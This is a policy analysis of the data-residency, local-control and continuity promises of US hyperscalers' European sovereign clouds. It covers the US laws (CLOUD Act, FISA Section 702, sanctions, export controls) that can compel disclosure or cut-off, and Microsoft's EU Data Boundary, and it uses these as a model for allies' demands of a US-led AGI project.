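# American sovereign cloud guarantees as a model for what allies would require of a US-led AGI project

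## What a sovereign cloud promises and why it bears on an AGI project

A sovereign cloud is a cloud computing service with added promises about where the customer's data is stored, who operates the service and which country's law governs it. Three American companies sell such services to European governments and firms: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre networks. Their customers worry that the US government could order an American company to hand over their data or stop serving them. An allied government would have similar worries if it came to rely on an American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Existing sovereign clouds show what an American supplier can promise a foreign government and the limits of those promises.

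### Cloud computing and Europe's dependence

Cloud computing means renting computing over the internet. Instead of buying servers and installing software on them, an organisation uses processing power, storage and finished applications from data centres that a provider maintains. Bômont (2025) explains in *Technical is political*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, that customers save on machines and staff and can add capacity at busy times. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure grew by an average of 32% a year from 2017 and reached about €282 billion in 2024.

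In exchange, the customer gives up most of the controls. Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the provider holds the accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure. A cloud customer needs the provider's cooperation every day, whereas a firm that runs a program on its own server can often keep using it for years after a dispute with the maker.

In Europe, the cloud provider is usually American. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European market. European providers hold 15%, and the two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European providers more than tripled their local cloud revenues between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% to 15%.

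The most recent figure is similar. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June 2026, put the three companies' share at over 70%, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) repeated the number in late November. The Commission's figure is probably not independent of Synergy's, since their figures for European providers match exactly. Other estimates range from Bômont's 65% for 2024 to the "up to 80 percent" that a French minister cited in 2025.

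Market share understates the dependence in some respects. Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026) cites an estimate by Cigref, an association of large French companies' IT chiefs, that 83% of what Europe spends on business software and cloud services goes to American firms. The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, found that most European countries use American clouds for defence work, either directly or through European contractors (Euronews, 2026). The Commission's target of a 30% market share for European providers by 2035, reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, would still leave 70% of the market with foreign companies.

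### The three promises

*A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How* (Rudolph, 2025) traces the phrase "sovereign cloud" to at least 2016, when it described French efforts to shield data from American law enforcement. The fear that Washington might switch services off became prominent in 2025, after the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Providers now use the phrase for services meant to address both fears, and it covers three separate promises.

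Data residency is the promise that the provider will store and process data only within a named territory. For a German tax office, this would mean that citizens' tax returns and their backups stay on machines inside the EU.

Local control is the promise that people and companies under local law run the service and decide who can access it. Suppose a European hospital's patient-record system breaks down and an engineer has to log in to repair it. Under local control, the engineer works for a European company under European law, and nobody in Seattle can open the records without that company's consent.

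Continuity of service is the promise that the service will keep working even if the provider or its government wants to stop it. A pensions agency with this guarantee could still make its monthly payments during a diplomatic rupture.

A provider can keep any one of these promises and break the others. The tax office's records can stay in Frankfurt while an administrator in the United States reads them over the network. The hospital's European engineers can have sole access to its system and still depend on software updates that an American company can withhold. Le Monde Informatique reports that European customers used to ask mainly which country their data was in, but now ask who really controls the infrastructure, who holds the encryption keys and whether they could move their data and applications elsewhere.

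### Three designs

Journal du Net cautions that the providers use the same vocabulary for very different approaches. In outline there are three.

- **A boundary inside a global cloud.** The hyperscaler keeps one worldwide system and adds rules and software controls that hold European customers' data in European data centres, which is the basis of much of Microsoft's offer.
- **A separate European subsidiary.** The hyperscaler builds a second cloud under a European company that it owns, as Amazon did with the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which EU residents operate and which has its own governance.
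- **A locally owned operator running American software.** A European company runs the hyperscaler's technology itself, as S3NS, a French firm under the control of the defence and electronics group Thales, does with Google's.

In the boundary and subsidiary designs, an American parent owns the operator, so a US order to the parent may be enough to compel the operator. S3NS has a French parent and is exposed to Washington mainly through its reliance on Google. The Commission has recognised this difference. Edelman and Lascano Tribin (2026) note in *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* that a consortium using S3NS won one of the Commission's own sovereign cloud contracts in April 2026.

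### Disclosure orders and cut-off orders

The CLOUD Act of 2018 and foreign-intelligence law let the US government compel an American provider to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Sanctions and export controls (rules that require a licence to supply certain technology to foreigners) let the government compel the provider to stop serving someone. Chavez calls the first power the "long arm" and the second the "kill switch".

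European debate often conflates foreign access to data with disruption of service. When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented the June 2026 proposals, she said one aim was that no outsider should hold a "kill switch" for the systems Europe depends on most. Yet Chavez notes that the American law she singled out for criticism was the CLOUD Act, which deals with disclosing data, not shutting off services. The think tank in the Euronews report likewise used "kill switch" for both subpoenas and sanctions. The text of the Commission's proposal was more careful and listed disruption of service and foreign laws on data access as separate risks.

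A defence against one kind of order may do nothing against the other. If the tax office encrypts its records and keeps the only key, a provider ordered by a US court to produce them can hand over only scrambled files. But if the Treasury Department orders the provider to stop serving the tax office, the key does not help, because the provider closes the accounts and the staff cannot reach their own files. Encryption has limits even against disclosure. Chavez explains that it protects data in storage or in transit, but a service that calculates tax has to read the figures, and encryption generally leaves the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) exposed. Confidential computing, a set of techniques that shield data during processing, narrows this gap but does not close it.

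Now suppose the tax office uses a local operator with its own copy of the American software. The operator can keep the system running for some time after a cut-off, though it will slowly become less secure without updates. But if the American company connects remotely to fix faults and can see the records when it does, a disclosure order can reach those records. Chavez's rule of thumb is that the risk of disclosure depends on access to the data, while the risk of a cut-off depends on American inputs, including chips, models and technical support as well as software. European ownership of the operator does not by itself remove either risk.

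A customer notices a cut-off at once but may never learn of a disclosure order, because the order can require the provider to keep it secret. American law also lets companies report national security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay. The US government can lift a cut-off, but disclosure can't be undone once an agency has read the file. But a short cut-off may do more harm than a long period of secret disclosure if the service pays pensions or dispatches ambulances.

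Contracts give customers the least protection against what they fear most, a binding order from Washington. They can restrain a company that acts on its own initiative, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any such order. When there is a binding order, a contract can lead to delay, publicity and a legal challenge, but according to Chavez, a sanctions order overrides any contract that conflicts with it.

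The likelihood of such an order is a matter of judgment. Rudolph, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the White House budget office, thought in August 2025 that a general cut-off of Europe was possible but remote, because transatlantic trade was worth €1.6 trillion a year and the attempt would wreck the market position of American technology. That argument is still persuasive for cloud services as a whole. But the economic risks did not prevent the June 2026 order that withdrew two of Anthropic's AI models from foreigners, including allies.

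### The ally as a customer

An AGI project is a state-led or state-supervised effort to build AGI. Definitions of AGI vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of development, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires that the system do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A project could be purely American, or several governments could sponsor and oversee it with the United States in the lead.

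There is no US-led AGI project at present, and private companies build the leading models. In September 2026, the White House issued a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). President Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Allies have shown interest in working with the United States on AI. *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026) lists Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Poland and New Zealand among the countries that endorsed an American declaration in October, but the declaration concerned using super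 intelligence in science.

If a project did take shape, an ally inside it would be in roughly the same position as a European tax office that uses an American cloud provider. It would depend on a system it does not own, run by operators who answer to US law. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may keep formal sovereignty but lose practical control over infrastructure central to defence, science and health. The problem extends beyond the EU. Japan's Noetra initiative, which develops Japanese models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction through its chips.

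The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that leave the ally worse off. A cloud customer deals with a company, which has commercial reasons to fight a US government order in court. In a state-run project, the same government could both supply the AGI and issue the order. A cloud customer can also switch providers, at some expense, while an ally might have no other AGI to switch to. Losing access also does more harm the more work the system does. A tax office that loses its cloud loses its records and programs, but its staff still know how to assess a return, which they might not if AGI had taken over that work.

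Allies have some bargaining power that a tax office buying cloud services lacks. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American AI industry depends on. They might also join the project as members with votes, which no hyperscaler offers its customers, instead of buying access.

Whether the sovereign cloud is a good model for such a project therefore depends on whether its promises are ones allied governments would want, and whether they hold when the US government orders the provider to break them. Data residency may matter less to an ally than to a tax office, because the most valuable thing in an AGI project is the model itself. Keeping an ally's documents on its own soil gives it no say over how others use that model and no assurance that it can still use the model next year. As for US orders, Chavez says that no guarantee puts an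 American-owned cloud or AI system beyond Washington's reach, and that only Washington can limit its own powers. This leaves open how long a locally owned operator could hold out with the software it already has, and whether anyone would let an ally hold a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, on the same terms.

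## The US laws that can force a provider to disclose data or stop a service

The US government relies mainly on four powers to make providers disclose data or stop a service. Prosecutors use the CLOUD Act to obtain data, and intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Treasury uses sanctions to stop a service, and the Commerce Department uses export controls.

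Suppose Germany's economics ministry keeps a file on a machine-tool maker that American officials suspect of supplying Iran. The file holds the company's letters to the ministry and the ministry's own notes on how Germany should respond to American pressure. The German subsidiary of an American cloud company stores the file in Frankfurt, employs German staff and keeps no copy in the United States.

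### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act came out of a drugs case in which a US judge issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft account and Microsoft refused to produce emails stored on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law on government access to stored messages and files, did not apply to data stored abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice complains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that some providers then refused similar orders even when the investigation concerned Americans and crimes inside the United States. The Microsoft case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in the government's favour by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018.

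The Act added a section to the 1986 law, titled *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, under which a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is located. The Justice Department says this gave investigators no new power. It points out that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its more than 60 member countries to be able to demand data that companies in their territory control, including data stored abroad. France, Spain and the UK claim such a power. That is a fair answer to the charge that the American law is unusual, but most of the world's large cloud companies are American, so the United States can use the power far more widely than France or Spain can.

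Prosecutors normally need a warrant to read the contents of an account. They must show a judge, in a sworn statement, probable cause to believe that a specific crime was committed and that the account contains evidence of it. Bulk collection is not allowed. Account details and connection records are easier to get, because the FBI can demand them in a national security letter without asking a judge. Under the U.S. Code, the government need not tell the customer about a warrant, and a judge can also forbid the provider to tell them.

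The law binds any provider under the jurisdiction of American courts, which always includes American companies and can include European ones. According to Justice Department guidance, a foreign company is more likely to fall under US jurisdiction the more it has deliberately directed its business at the United States. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne, who advised Germany's interior ministry in 2025, thought that offering cloud services to American customers could be enough in a case about those services. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reported on their opinion after a freedom-of-information request made it public.

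Whether a US order reaches the Frankfurt server depends on how the court interprets "control". Some American courts ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could get the data in practice. A parent that wholly owns its subsidiary will usually meet both tests. The Cologne scholars concluded that a US court could order the parent to instruct its German subsidiary to hand over data, and could punish the parent if it refused.

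Prosecutors investigating the machine-tool maker could therefore persuade an American judge that the company's letters to the ministry contain evidence of sanctions evasion. They would serve the warrant on the American parent, which would tell the subsidiary to copy the letters in Frankfurt. The officials' notes would be harder to get with a warrant, because they describe a plan for dealing with Washington, which is not evidence of a crime.

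The Cologne scholars think the duty to disclose would probably not apply if only the ministry holds the encryption key. But they warn that American courts expect companies to preserve information they know a court may need, and that a provider that deliberately locks itself out risks fines or prosecution. This warning seems too cautious for encryption that a company offers to all its customers. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it provided only the dates when the user had opened the account and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

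### Orders that conflict with European law

The ministry's file names officials and company staff, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. The order must rest on an international agreement, or the company must have another lawful ground for the transfer. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper with funding from Microsoft, concludes that Article 48 can bar a company from obeying a US order if there is no such agreement or ground. The company must then risk being held in contempt by a US court for refusing the order or being fined in Europe up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for obeying it.

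Prosecutors can avoid the conflict by asking the German authorities to collect the letters under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The German authorities would then review the request under German law. The United States entered into its first such treaty in 1977, with Switzerland, because American investigators could not see into Swiss bank accounts (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*, 2020). A request can take many months, and American prosecutors have no duty to try this route first.

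The CLOUD Act also gives providers a right to object, but only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider has 14 days to ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order. The judge can agree only if disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice favour the provider. The judge weighs the American interest in the investigation, the foreign government's interest in preventing disclosure, the penalties the provider would face and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. The provider may also tell the foreign government about the order, even if the judge has forbidden it to tell the customer.

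To qualify, a government needs an executive agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. The agreement lets each country's investigators send orders about serious crimes directly to providers in the other country. The US attorney general must first certify to Congress that the partner protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress reviews the agreement every five years.

Few allies have one:

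- **United Kingdom:** The agreement took effect in October 2022, and the two governments renewed it in November 2024, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*
- **Australia:** An agreement has been in force since January 2024.
- **Canada:** Formal negotiations began in 2022 but have not produced an agreement, as Salgado (2026) explains in *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs*.
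- **European Union:** Negotiators had made substantial progress before the change of US administration in 2025. Participants in an Atlantic Council workshop in May 2026 described the talks as frozen, mainly because Washington had lost interest.

Germany therefore does not qualify. The Cologne scholars conclude that German companies have no legal protection against these orders, which goes a little too far, because the CLOUD Act left in place comity, an older doctrine that allows American judges to take foreign law into account. But the doctrine gives judges wide discretion, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against disclosure did not stop an American court from ordering it.

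An executive agreement would be of limited help to the ministry. It would give the provider the right to object and to warn Berlin, but the judge could still rule for the prosecutors. The Atlantic Council notes that the statute does not specify how much weight the judge should give each factor. According to the Justice Department's guidance, both governments can also keep using their ordinary legal powers outside the agreement.

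A CLOUD Act agreement mainly benefits the ally's own police. By October 2024 British authorities had sent 20,142 orders to American providers, while the United States had used the agreement far less. Salgado, who handled government data requests at Google for many years, considers this benefit reason enough for Canada to seek a deal. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* argues that the gains would be marginal and that Canada would give up the principle that foreign surveillance of Canadians needs approval from a Canadian institution. The argument about Canadian approval is more relevant to a government whose main fear is disclosure to Washington.

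An agreement also gives Washington influence over the ally's own laws. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud data readable to investigators. In response, members of Congress from both parties questioned whether Britain should keep its agreement. In 2026 lawmakers gave Canada a similar warning about its surveillance bill.

### Section 702

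Intelligence agencies could use Section 702 to seek the officials' notes without evidence of a crime. The Congressional Research Service describes the procedure in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and send directives to providers.

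The agencies may target only foreigners they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, but no judge reviews each target. The purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence, which the law defines to include information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs. Notes on how the German government will respond to the US government would easily meet that definition. So would the questions an allied foreign ministry put to an American AGI system, and those questions might reveal more about the ministry's intentions than its files do. The US government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

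The provider has to help in a way that keeps the surveillance secret, so the ministry would not find out. The provider, not the ministry, can challenge a directive before the surveillance court. The government can ask the same court to order the provider to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Yahoo challenged a directive under a predecessor law in 2008 and lost. People in the EU can complain to a review court the United States set up in 2022, but it does not tell them whether the agencies have collected their data.

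In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must cooperate. The law had covered telephone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications firms with access to messages. It now also covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Senate intelligence committee described this as a technical update in its *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), in the Congressional Record. Critics thought it could force ordinary Americans to help with surveillance. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for one type of provider, which is classified but widely thought to be cloud data centres. Such a promise is easier to change than a statute. Under the new wording, a company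 that only maintains the building and machines in Frankfurt could count as a provider, if American law reaches it at all.

Section 702's reach outside the United States is less clear. The Congressional Research Service describes it as surveillance through communications systems inside the United States. The Cologne scholars think it also covers foreign servers that an American company controls, and that foreign subsidiaries generally have to comply. The American law professor Stephen Vladeck wrote an opinion for Germany's data protection authorities in 2021. According to a summary on JD Supra, he thought Section 702 might not apply to data that only non-Americans store abroad, but he did not think a company could escape it by citing the GDPR.

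On the Cologne reading, Section 702 would probably apply to the ministry's provider because its parent company is American. A wholly European provider would be less exposed to Section 702, but American intelligence agencies could still collect its data. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, allows them to collect data abroad without any provider's help, for instance by exploiting security flaws.

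Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it has continued. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire and the surveillance court can still enforce them. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Supporters want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office, but as of 18 November they had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

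Neither outcome would do much for the German ministry. The main reform under discussion would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, but would not protect foreigners. If Congress lets the law expire for good, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That change would help a private citizen in Germany a great deal, but a ministry less, because the law counts foreign governments as foreign powers.

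### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and their nationals after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The president usually signs an executive order describing whom the government can target. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then puts people and organisations on a public list, often without warning, so that they cannot move their money first.

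Once someone is on the list, Americans and American companies must freeze that person's property and stop providing them with funds, goods or services. A cloud account is a service, so an American provider has to close or suspend it. The prohibition applies to every American company at once, so the Treasury does not need to write to Microsoft or Amazon. The Treasury can fine a company that broke the rules by mistake, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Companies therefore have good reason to cut off more than the law requires.

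In October 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned the defence and energy ministries of Turkey, a NATO ally, over a military operation in Syria. It gave companies about a month to wind down existing contracts, but removed the ministries from its sanctions list after nine days. The German economics ministry is an unlikely target, but belonging to an allied government would not legally protect it.

Local incorporation offers some legal protection. Most sanctions programmes bind American companies and their foreign branches, but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. The main exceptions concern Cuba and Iran. The German subsidiary might therefore be free to keep serving the ministry after a listing. But its American parent could not send updates, fix faults or run shared systems for that service, and the subsidiary could itself break American law by causing the parent to do so. A subsidiary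 that depends on its parent every day would soon have to stop the service. The provider might also need a Treasury licence to help the ministry retrieve its file.

The quickest remedy is a Treasury licence, which can allow a particular transaction or a whole category of them, including a period for customers to move elsewhere. The ministry could also ask the Treasury to remove it from the list, or it could sue in an American court. The listing normally remains in force during the case. Judges give the government wide latitude on national security, and the government can show them classified evidence that the other side never sees.

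The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. It covers only those listed in its annex, mainly on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added new US sanctions on the ministry to the annex, the German subsidiary would be legally required to ignore them, but it would still lack the parent's software and staff.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main US system of export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls apply to goods, software and technology, even after they leave the United States. A German company with no American owner can therefore need an American licence to pass on American software. This makes export controls a greater threat than most sanctions to a locally owned operator running an American company's cloud software.

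Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Ordinary business software can usually go to Germany without one, but the bureau can add particular recipients to its public Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send them specified items.

The rules also cover some transfers within the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. A German engineer in Seattle may therefore need a licence to work on code that an American colleague can read without one. US permanent residents are exempt. The rule could apply to allied scientists on loan to an American AGI project, so membership of the project would not guarantee them access to its technology.

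The bureau's fastest tool is the "is informed" letter. The export rules let it notify a company that a certain transfer now needs a licence because it poses an unacceptable risk, such as helping someone build weapons. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the notice. The bureau can give the notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days. It does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone outside the government. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and Nvidia disclosed the order to investors a few days later.

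A company can apply for a licence or appeal within the Commerce Department, but the restriction usually stays in force in the meantime. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the law that courts normally use to review agency actions. A company can still argue in court that the bureau violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but those arguments are much harder to win than a claim that the decision was unreasonable.

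A letter about the German ministry would go to its cloud provider. It might require a licence for new software, security updates or technical help that involves controlled technology. It would not give Washington the ministry's file, and it would not normally outlaw software that the ministry had already received lawfully and runs itself. If the software runs on the provider's computers, the letter's effect depends partly on whether using software over the internet counts as an export. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made that question urgent.

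The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called that order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm noted that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. It advised companies to check whether foreign staff could reach such a model indirectly, for example through an office program that sends requests to it in the background.

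### The providers' reply

Cloud companies respond that government orders are rare, specific and open to challenge. A Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate in June 2025 that American requests for data had to be precisely defined and that the company had never had to hand over the French public-sector data in question, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

To get a CLOUD Act warrant, prosecutors need a judge's approval and evidence of a particular crime. Providers can challenge warrants in court, and Microsoft fought one for emails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court. But Microsoft can refuse only requests that lack a valid legal basis, and it has to ask the American authorities for permission before telling the customer. A local executive may also not know about a secret order to the parent company, so a sincere statement that none has ever arrived is weaker evidence than it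 sounds.

The reply is less convincing for Section 702. Each directive may concern particular accounts, but the agencies had almost 350,000 targets in a single year, and no judge approved them individually. Cut-off orders against allied governments are rare, but a company usually has to stop the service before challenging sanctions or an export-control letter. With a warrant, it can often withhold the data until the court rules on its challenge.

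## Microsoft's promise to keep European data in Europe

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a promise to business and government customers in Europe to store and process most of their data there. In 2025 Microsoft added promises about who can log in to its European systems, who holds the encryption keys, and what it would do if a government ordered it to stop serving Europe.

### What the boundary covers

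Microsoft announced the EU Data Boundary in May 2021. Its *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* defines the boundary as an area in which the company has "committed to store and process Customer Data and personal data". The commitment applies to Microsoft's main business services: the Azure cloud platform, Microsoft 365 (which includes Outlook, Word and Teams), the Dynamics 365 business software and the Power Platform tools for building applications. The area covers the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, but not Britain, Canada or Japan.

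Microsoft (2025) completed the boundary in three phases, each for a different kind of data:

- **January 2023, customer data:** This is whatever the customer puts into the service, such as documents, emails and recordings.
- **January 2024, personal data in system logs:** The logs record what happens in the service, including who did what and when. Microsoft replaces names with codes, but it keeps the means to trace a code back to a person.
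- **February 2025, support data:** This is what a customer sends when asking for technical help, such as a screenshot or a description of the fault. Microsoft promises to store this data in Europe but not to process it only there.

Suppose the German economics ministry stores its file on the machine-tool maker with Microsoft. The manufacturer's letters and the officials' notes are customer data. The record that an official opened a letter at 9:14 is log data. If a letter won't open and the official sends the help desk a screenshot, the screenshot is support data.

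The residency promise is contractual. Microsoft's Product Terms, which are part of the customer's agreement, list the services the promise covers. But data still leaves Europe in "limited circumstances", which Microsoft sets out in online documentation that it revises as its services change.

Microsoft's change log for this documentation shows that the exceptions have mostly shrunk for older services but grown for AI. In June 2024, for example, Microsoft stopped sending some customer data from Azure DevOps, a set of tools for programmers, to the United States. The next month it added an option for running AI models that may process customer data outside Europe. In November 2025 it announced end-to-end processing of AI data within the boundary (Microsoft, 2025), but in January 2026 it added the use of Anthropic's models to the list of continuing transfers. In April it added the Copilot AI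 assistants in several products to the services that regularly send some data out. An ally interested mainly in AI would therefore get a weaker residency promise than one that wanted email and file storage.

Customers also have to choose the right settings. An Azure customer must pick a European region for many services and change a separate setting to keep its support data in Europe. A Microsoft 365 customer that buys the option to store data in several parts of the world falls outside the boundary altogether, even if it is based in Europe.

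### What can still leave Europe

The largest exception is remote access. Microsoft has maintenance teams around the world, and an engineer outside Europe may need to log in to a European system to repair it. European privacy law treats this as a transfer of data, even though the data stays on a European server. According to Microsoft, engineers rarely need to see customer data because automated tools fix most faults. When they do, they get access only to what the task requires, only for as long as it takes, and from specially restricted computers. Customers of many services can also turn on Customer Lockbox, which generally keeps engineers out until the customer approves.

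Security work is another exception. Microsoft combines logs from around the world to spot attacks, such as one account logging in from two continents within minutes. It keeps the combined logs mainly in the United States, along with some support data and, in rare cases, customer data. Combining the logs means that an attack on a customer in Asia can help Microsoft protect one in Germany. But keeping them in the United States means that an American agency could demand them without any argument over whether its powers extend abroad. The logs would not contain the ministry's notes, but if Microsoft had to match the codes to names, they might show which officials were working late on the file.

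Some support data also leaves Europe. Microsoft may store the titles of support cases outside Europe, and the details too if a case goes to the engineers who build the product. A careless title, such as "Cannot open draft reply on Iran sanctions", could reveal information the ministry thought would stay in Frankfurt. Data from Microsoft's consulting work is also outside the boundary and is stored in American data centres.

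Customers send data out themselves when they email someone in Washington or open a file while travelling outside Europe. Using Teams for ordinary telephone calls also sends data out, because Microsoft copies its table of assigned phone numbers around the world to route calls. A few services are outside the boundary entirely, typically because Microsoft cannot deliver them through a regional system, according to its *Services excluded from the EU Data Boundary*.

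### Orders to disclose data

Even without these exceptions, the boundary would not stop a disclosure order, because the CLOUD Act applies to data wherever the provider stores it. For such orders, Microsoft has separately promised to tell the customer about a demand "unless legally prohibited from doing so", as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft EU Data Boundary* (2021). It has also promised to challenge every government request for the personal data of a European business or public body "where there is a lawful basis for doing so".

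Both qualifications matter because a gag order removes the duty to notify, and a valid warrant may leave no lawful basis for a challenge. *What does Microsoft's EU Data Boundary actually mean?* quotes a further promise to compensate customers' users if Microsoft harms them by disclosing data in violation of the GDPR. An official whose personal details reached Washington unlawfully might have a claim, but the promise would not compensate the ministry for losing the secrecy of its negotiating position. The article concludes that Microsoft could presumably still hand over data from inside the boundary if a government compelled it.

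A Microsoft lawyer confirmed this under oath. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) called Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, to a hearing on 10 June 2025 as part of an investigation into public procurement. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the senators asked him to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without explicit French consent. Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee it, but that no such transfer had ever happened. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

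The answer caused a stir, but it only described the law. An honest lawyer for Amazon or Google would have had to say much the same about data their companies control. Carniaux's assurance that no transfer had happened is harder to assess because, as Microsoft explains in a footnote to one of its compliance documents, American law does not let providers confirm or deny receiving a particular secret demand. The assurance is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminal warrants than about intelligence orders.

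The same footnote refers customers to Microsoft's twice-yearly report on national security orders for the fullest picture the law allows. But that report gives figures in broad ranges, so a European ministry cannot tell from it whether any of the orders concerned its data.

### European oversight of Microsoft's engineers

Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* (2025) introduced Data Guardian in June 2025. Under the original plan, Microsoft's own staff in Europe would approve and monitor engineers' remote access to European systems. Microsoft announced a new version in Paris on 20 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that a "trusted European partner" will oversee the engineers' remote logins instead of Microsoft's staff. A second tool, Production Touch Ledger,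 will record the logins so that any alteration can be detected. Microsoft was still rolling out Data Guardian in October, sixteen months after first announcing it.

The change to an outside partner is an improvement because an independent European company, unlike Microsoft's German subsidiary, takes no instructions from an American parent. An American court would also struggle to punish the partner if it has no business in the United States. If an engineer in Seattle tried to log in and copy the ministry's letters under a secret order, the partner might notice. How much this helps depends on whether the partner can block a login or only watch it.

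Data Guardian does not stop Microsoft from copying files through a software update. Microsoft writes and regularly updates the software that runs on its European servers, and an update could make the service copy certain files as part of its normal operation, without any engineer logging in. A partner that monitors logins would not detect this unless it also inspected the updates, which would take far more staff and expertise. Monitoring logins also does not protect the ministry from being cut off, since Microsoft can comply with a cut-off order by closing the ministry's account.

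Microsoft's *One year on* reports that a board made up only of European nationals now oversees the company's activities in Europe. European directors answer to European law and could refuse an instruction that broke it. A refusal might delay a disclosure order or make it public. But a parent company can normally replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns, and Microsoft's American engineers may be able to reach the data without the board's help.

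### Encryption keys that the customer holds

Microsoft has long encrypted the data it stores, but whoever holds the keys can decrypt it. The June 2025 announcement included External Key Management, which lets the customer keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys, either in its own building or with a company it trusts. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that the feature became generally available in October 2026.

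In outline, the ministry's letters would go through four steps:

1. Microsoft's storage service encrypts a letter with a data key.
2. The service locks the data key with the ministry's master key and stores the locked data key beside the letter. The master key never leaves the ministry's device.
3. When an official opens the letter, the service sends the locked data key to the device, which unlocks it and sends it back.
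4. The service uses the data key to decrypt the letter in the memory of a Microsoft server, and then shows it to the official.

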